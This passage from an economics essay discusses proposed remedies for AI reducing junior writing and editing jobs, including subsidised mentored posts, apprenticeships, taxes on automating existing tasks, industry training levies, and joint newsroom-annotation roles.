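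Finally, AI may come to need less human judgement. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that AI can generate real knowledge where something checks the answer, as in games and formal proofs, but they are more doubtful about open-ended text, which has no such check. Extending the argument to prose means assuming that AI can learn to recognise faults that people have not yet pointed out, or that existing books and edits already contain enough examples. Ide also raises the possibility that AI could pass experts' unwritten skills directly to novices. If it did this well, the loss of junior jobs would matter much less.

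### Proposed remedies

Ide suggests subsidising junior posts that come with good mentors, supporting apprenticeships or training like a doctor's residency, and taxing or limiting some uses of AI for entry-level work. His model implies that a subsidy should depend on who teaches the junior. Paying a website to hire a junior who only checks a chatbot's spelling would raise employment, but the junior would not learn to be an editor.

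Garicano points to Singapore's SkillsFuture scheme, which refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training in judgement. Such schemes reduce the employer's risk of losing a trained worker to a rival, but they also pay for some posts that would have existed anyway. In the invented example, a government that subsidised all 4,000 entrants to restore the 3,000 missing posts would pay a third more than necessary.

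Kellogg Insight mentions two other options: trainees could accept lower pay for a period after training, or governments could fund apprenticeships with grants or loans. Both would be costly, so it suggests that universities instead prepare graduates to start above the level AI can reach alone. Rayo believes this would require teaching general principles that apply to many kinds of work. For writers, teachers would have to make some of the corrections that editors make now, which would help only if they had time to give detailed criticism. This would also shift much of the cost from employers to students or taxpayers.

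Afrouzi and colleagues propose a tax on profits from automating existing tasks and a subsidy at the same rate for spending on new ones. They warn against taxing AI as a whole, because that would also discourage uses that create junior work. Automating old tasks is hard to separate from creating new ones, because a firm can do both, as when a publisher uses AI to draft routine articles and launches a new magazine with the savings.

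Acemoglu and colleagues propose the most drastic remedy. If knowledge has fallen too far, a regulator would first suspend personalised AI advice until people had rebuilt that knowledge, then permanently limit the advice's accuracy. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* calls this politically infeasible and favours better ways of pooling knowledge that people have checked. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that better pooling always helps. For writing, one example would be an archive of edited drafts that includes the editors' reasons.

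These economists do not propose developer-funded fellowships or permanent annotation staff, but their reasoning applies to both. One-year fellowships at $60,000 for the 3,000 missing entrants would cost $180 million a year, about what Mercor paid its contractors in 45 days at its August 2026 rate. The industry could afford that, but any developer that paid alone would be training people for its rivals. Garicano suggests that competitors share training costs through a consortium. Each company would still gain by staying out while the others paid, so a compulsory levy would probably be more reliable.

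A developer would keep more of the benefit of training permanent staff, because people with secure jobs are less likely to leave. Permanent staff would also have time to learn from experienced colleagues and less reason to use a chatbot secretly. But a developer that can still hire experienced editors has little reason to take on beginners, and people who only judge text may never learn to write it. A joint post could avoid both problems by having a junior spend half the week in a newsroom and half annotating, with the developer paying part of the newsroom's costs.
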